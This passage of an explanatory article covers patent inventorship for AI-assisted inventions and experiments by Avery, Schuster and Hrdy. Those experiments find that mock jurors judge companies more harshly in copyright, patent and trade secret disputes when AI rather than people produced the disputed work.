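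An AI invention in Schuster's sense therefore can't get a valid US patent, so neither the user nor the developer has anything to own except perhaps a trade secret. The decision didn't settle what happens when a person and an AI system work together. The USPTO's guidance of November 28, 2025, treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment, so the AI's contribution doesn't count toward inventorship.

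If a human conceived the invention, the patent generally goes to that person's employer, which is usually the company using the AI. Current law therefore often favors the same owner as Schuster did, but it does so because the company employs the inventor rather than because it values the patent most.

In August 2026 the law review *IDEA* published a criticism of the guidance. The lawyers who wrote it argue that the USPTO confuses who conceived an invention with whom the law allows a patent to name. If an AI system supplied an essential part of the idea, the human's conception may be incomplete, in which case the patent names the wrong inventor. An owner can usually correct such a mistake by adding the missing inventor, but nobody can add an AI system. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026), the Federal Circuit held a patent invalid because its owner couldn't find a missing human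 inventor and so couldn't add him.

Drug research shows how hard it can be to decide who counts as an inventor. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used AI to design new antibiotics. The system generated almost 30 million candidate structures, and the team made and tested 22 compounds. One of them, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had set the goal and the criteria, but they didn't know DN1's structure until the AI produced it. If they did no more than that, they resemble Jack Byrd, who only had a goal, but they have a better claim to be inventors if they used their own judgment to shape the search.

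The critics want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. This would remove the risk that a patent fails because an AI system did part of the inventing. But Congress or the courts would still have to decide who the owner is when there is no human inventor to pass on the rights. For example, if a drug company rents an AI system that designs a drug, both the company and the AI developer could claim to own the drug.

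## Experiments on how people judge companies that use AI

The 2018 article treats companies that invent with AI as potential patent owners. These companies can also be sued if what their AI produces infringes someone else's rights. Schuster and Joseph Avery of the University of Miami, who researches how people perceive AI, study whether people judge a company more harshly for using AI to do something it could have paid people to do, when the result is the same. According to Schuster's CV, he first presented the project on July 29, 2023, at the annual conference of the Academy of Legal Studies in Business.

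*AI Artists on the Stand* (2025), by Avery and Schuster, opens with two accidents at Amazon warehouses. In 2018 a robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, which sent 24 workers to the hospital and made international headlines. A few months earlier, a person had caused the same kind of accident in Indiana, but it got little publicity. The difference in publicity suggests that people react differently when a machine causes an accident, though the two accidents may have differed in other ways too.

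In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short story, change one detail and randomly assign each participant one version to read. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail is the likely cause. It was harder to establish cause in Schuster's studies of women's patent applications, because inventors' gender isn't randomly assigned. The drawback of vignette experiments is that participants are judging a story and have nothing at stake.

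### Copyright: an advertisement in an artist's style

The first experiment, in July 2023, used a scenario about an emerging painter named Jessica Cassatt. A large company wants its advertising to look "youthful, inclusive, and intellectually bold" and asks for images in Cassatt's style. In one version it hires a freelance designer, and in the other it uses an AI image generator. In both versions, the company gets ten images that draw on a broad knowledge of art, including Cassatt's paintings, and prints one in ads across the country. Cassatt believes the company has "ripped off" her work and sues.

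Avery and Schuster recruited 410 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and removed 13 who failed attention checks. Participants saw Cassatt's painting and the company's image side by side. So that the results wouldn't depend on one picture, the researchers used two pairs of images and swapped which image in each pair was the original. They also told participants that a work infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to the original, and that sharing a style isn't enough.

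Participants then rated their agreement with a series of statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI detail made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Statement or quality rated | Average, human designer | Average, AI generator | p-value |
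|---|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | below .001 |
| As the artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 | below .001 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 | below .001 |
| The infringement seems willful | 3.38 | 3.81 | .03 |
| Creating the image was ethical | 2.88 | 2.12 | below .001* |
| Using it was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 | below .001* |
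| The image took more effort than the original | 2.32 | 1.19 | below .001* |
| Beauty of the image | 2.41 | 1.91 | .02* |
| Creativity of the image | 2.46 | 1.97 | .03* |
| Overall resemblance to the original | 3.81 | 4.10 | .44* |

*Avery and Schuster raised these p-values to account for the number of questions, since running many tests will produce some gaps by chance.

The gap on infringement is moderate. If one participant is picked at random from each group, the one who read about AI will be more inclined to find infringement about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The gap hardly changed when the researchers controlled for age, gender, race and familiarity with art and AI. But the full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in people's answers, so most disagreement about the case had nothing to do with AI.

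Participants in the AI group chose more severe remedies on a four-step scale that ran from no punishment to an injunction (a court order to stop) plus damages. When they had to name a sum between $0 and $30,000, they awarded an average of $7,719, against $5,931 in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). *AI art may lead to more lawsuits*, a news item from Schuster's own school, the Terry College of Business, reports the two sums without that caveat. It also says that most participants in the AI group were ready to hold the company liable. The journal article doesn't give that share. It reports averages, and the AI group's average liability rating of 3.20 is barely above the midpoint of the scale.

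A colleague suggested that people might resent AI only when big businesses use it, so in October 2023 Avery and Schuster repeated the experiment, asking 204 new participants about a small business. They kept only the three main legal questions and used one pair of images. The average rating for infringement was 2.77 when the business used AI and 1.95 when it didn't, a gap almost as large as in the earlier experiment. The gaps on similarity and willingness to sue were also significant.

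### Why the same picture looks more like copying

Avery described the effect as a change in perception, saying "It's as if our vision has changed" in the University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025). The ratings of beauty and creativity support this, but the ratings of how alike the two images looked don't, because they didn't differ significantly between the groups. The groups did differ clearly on whether the works were "substantially similar", which participants judged right after learning that this phrase decides who wins.

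That pattern fits another explanation, which Avery and Schuster take from an experiment by Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan. Participants in that study rated a copy as more similar to the original when told the original took two months to make rather than ten minutes, although the time spent can't change how alike two pictures look. The researchers concluded that people who think a copier has behaved badly want to punish the copier, and find the similarity that allows them to. Participants in the Cassatt experiment likewise thought using AI was less fair and took less effort. But that experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and it could have missed a small difference in how alike the images looked.

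Participants may also have read more into the AI version than it stated. Both versions mention a knowledge base that included Cassatt's paintings. A human designer would have gained this knowledge by looking at the paintings, but participants may have assumed that a software company copied them to train the image generator. Artists were already suing over such copying by 2023. Some participants may therefore have blamed the company for how the generator was trained, which is a separate legal question from whether one image infringes another. Testing a version in which the generator was trained only on licensed art would show how much this affects people's judgments.

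### Patents: a product that AI designed

Avery and Schuster (2025), in *When Machines Invent*, extended this research to patents. Participants read about a hypothetical dispute over a device that allegedly infringed a patent. Some read that human engineers had designed the device, and others read that AI had. The AI group was significantly more likely to find infringement, awarded higher damages, and judged the company's business practices less ethical.

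This is the clearest of the three cases, because how a product came about doesn't matter in patent infringement law. A court only compares the product with the patent's claims. A company infringes even if its engineers had never heard of the patent, so it is no defense that its software came up with the product independently, just as it would be no defense if a person had. The essay therefore calls the effect "legally irrelevant but psychologically powerful".

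Damages normally compensate the patent owner, whose loss is the same whoever designed the device. But a judge can raise them to as much as three times the amount if the infringement was willful, which depends largely on what the company knew. Using AI might well help the defendant here, because a company that didn't realize its software had reproduced a patented design is less blameworthy than one whose engineers copied it on purpose.

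The human-inventor rule makes the result more awkward for companies, because a business whose AI designs a product on its own can't patent the design but is still liable if the design infringes someone else's patent.

### Trade secrets: information from a competitor's website

The third study, *The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law*, has an additional co-author, Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers Law School, and is forthcoming in the *Stanford Journal of Law, Economics & Business*. It won the Academy of Legal Studies in Business's Holmes-Cardozo award in 2026, and Schuster presented it at a plenary session of the Intellectual Property Scholars Conference at Stanford that August.

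A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the experiment, participants read about a competitor that extracted such information from a company's website. One group read that the competitor used AI, and the other read that it had a team of workers do the same thing by hand. According to a summary from Hrdy's institute at Rutgers, 73.3% of the AI group held the competitor liable, compared with 60.3% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also tended to set higher damages.

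The gap doesn't mean the same thing as the patent result, because a trade secret case is partly about how the defendant got the information. Competitors may lawfully learn a trade secret by working it out themselves or by taking apart a product they bought, but they break the law if they use "improper means", such as theft or bribery. Courts ask whether the conduct met the standards of "commercial morality" and whether the owner could have foreseen and prevented it.

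In a 1970 case, DuPont was building a chemical plant that would use a secret process, and someone hired photographers to fly over it before the roof was on. The photographers broke no aviation law and did not trespass. The court still held that the flight could be improper, because DuPont couldn't reasonably be expected to cover an unfinished factory.

In *Compulife v. Newman*, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied similar reasoning to software. Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes from its database. According to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken a person "thousands of man-hours". Anyone could look up a single quote, so no single quote was secret, but the court held in 2020 that taking so many could still be misappropriation.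 It sent the case back to the trial court and in 2024 upheld a judgment for Compulife, while noting that collecting data with software can be legitimate.

A judge, not a jury, tried that case, so jurors' prejudice can't explain the court's concern about automation. After *Compulife*, a juror who holds the use of AI against a defendant may simply be applying the law. Hrdy, Avery and Schuster argue that trade secret law leaves far more room for anti-AI bias than patent law does, because liability so often depends on whether the defendant did something wrong. This focus on wrongdoing also makes it harder to show that the extra 13 points reflect bias.

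The experiment rules out part of the reasoning in *Compulife*, because the workers in the other version took the same information. The remaining argument is that a website owner can be expected to guard against people but not against AI. This argument will probably weaken as automated visitors become common, because courts may then expect owners to prepare for them. Websites already limit how many requests one visitor can make. David Almeling, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in O'Melveny's *Will Jurors Penalize AI?* (2026), says the meaning of "improper" has changed since before the digital era.

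Nikhil Pradhan, another practicing lawyer, doubts that the AI label can be neatly separated from what people associate with it. In Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, he suggests that the study may have picked up a broader anxiety about automation. People may also see automation as a sign of intent, since someone who sends a bot is probably trying to take a whole database, unlike someone who fills in a web form ten times. A third version of the story, with an ordinary bot like the one in *Compulife*, could test whether the anxiety is about automation in general. If participants judged the bot as harshly as the AI, the penalty would be for automation.

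### Would real juries do the same?

The best evidence for the copyright result is that other researchers found it too. In *The AI Penalty*, Lee and Moshirnia (2024) ran their own simulated lawsuit over visual works. Participants who believed a work was AI-generated rated the same work lower, which Lee and Moshirnia call a "merit penalty", and were more likely to find that it infringed, which they call the "litigation penalty". Lee and Moshirnia also tested fair use, which Avery and Schuster hadn't, and found that participants were less likely to accept it as a defense for an AI-generated work. A defendant who loses on similarity may have no other defense.

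Both teams describe their finding as a first. Schuster was presenting the project about six months before Lee and Moshirnia's February 2024 paper, but *AI Artists on the Stand* didn't appear in a journal until 2025. The two teams got the same result with different materials, which is more useful to know than who was first. The patent and trade secret findings don't yet have this kind of independent support.

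Survey participants spend minutes on a case and hear no witnesses, while real jurors may hear days of evidence about what the defendant did. The company's use of AI could matter less to jurors after all that evidence, or more if the plaintiff's lawyer keeps bringing it up.

Jurors also have to agree, which might widen the gap. If 60.3% of potential jurors favor liability, a randomly chosen jury of six will start with a majority for liability about 55% of the time. If 73.3% do, it will start with one about 80% of the time. Early majorities usually prevail, so a 13-point gap between individuals could become a 25-point gap between juries. This rough calculation leaves out what jurors learn from the trial and from each other, as well as lawyers' ability to question potential jurors and have some removed.

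Jessica Kaempf, who litigates trade secret cases, says in Fenwick's *Can Jurors’ ‘Anti-AI Bias’ Affect Trade Secret Litigation?* that bias against AI will vary with jurors' knowledge of AI and with regional attitudes. She also says it may fade as AI becomes normal. Avery goes further, saying, "As we get used to AI, our reactions could flip."

Avery and Schuster base a similar expectation on the psychology of association, which Schuster had used earlier to measure the fame of trademarks. If people link AI with uncreative work, hearing that AI made a picture will make it seem worse, but new experiences can change the link. In their data, people who knew more about generative AI were no easier or harder on defendants overall. This result doesn't show whether the gap between the human and AI versions was smaller among those people, which would test the expectation more directly.

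The copyright data come from 2023, when image generators were new to most of the public. The patent and trade secret papers from 2025 still found a penalty, so it doesn't seem to have been a brief reaction to the first of these tools. But the three studies used different scenarios and questions, so they can't show whether the penalty is growing or shrinking. Repeating the Cassatt experiment unchanged every year or two would show how it changes.

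### Advice for companies, lawyers and lawmakers

Avery and Schuster advise companies to count legal risk as part of the cost of using AI. They expect this to affect small businesses most, because small businesses can least afford either a lawsuit or a human designer. Some may give up on new images altogether. The extra risk falls mainly on companies whose images or products are similar enough to someone else's to cause a dispute, and a company can reduce it by checking for such similarities before publishing.

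In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Hrdy warns that using AI to find a competitor's secrets "might itself count against you". But AI can also help a defendant. Information that anyone can easily discover by proper means isn't a trade secret, so if an AI tool makes something easy to find, the owner may have no secret left to protect. According to Rutgers, Hrdy also told the legal news service Law360 that the results don't mean "that AI use will always be seen as improper."

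Lawyers for copyright owners will probably notice the advantage. Avery and Schuster predict that these lawyers will sue users of AI more often and prefer jury trials, and that defendants who know the odds will settle on worse terms. Each victory would encourage more lawsuits. These are predictions rather than findings, and participants who said they would sue didn't have to pay a lawyer. A real artist with a weak case and a few thousand dollars at stake might well decide not to sue.

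Avery and Schuster mention public education and instructions from judges as possible remedies. An instruction would have to be specific, because the gap appeared in the Cassatt experiment even though participants had read that style isn't protected. Nobody had told them to ignore the use of AI. In a patent case, a judge could properly tell jurors to ignore it, or keep the information from them if it had no bearing on any issue. In a trade secret case, the same instruction might misstate the law, because the jury has to consider how the defendant got the information.

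Avery and Schuster discuss the findings somewhat differently. Avery has warned that punishing works because AI helped to make them could discourage innovation. Their article makes the same argument about copyright, whose purpose is to encourage new works, but without claiming that the bias is wrong. Schuster has stayed closer to that neutral position in public. He told the Terry College of Business that people "may apply the law differently when AI is involved", and that he expects defendants to lose cases they would otherwise have won. He asked whether it would be bad for society if people stopped using such cheap creative tools for fear of lawsuits, and answered, "I don't know." He said human artists would welcome it and technology enthusiasts would call it terrible. He does think the findings "should inform policy moving forward".

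Schuster, Avery and two other co-authors are collecting data on what makes songs sound "substantially similar", the same legal test that the Cassatt participants had to apply. This time, they are using music-generating AI as part of their research method.
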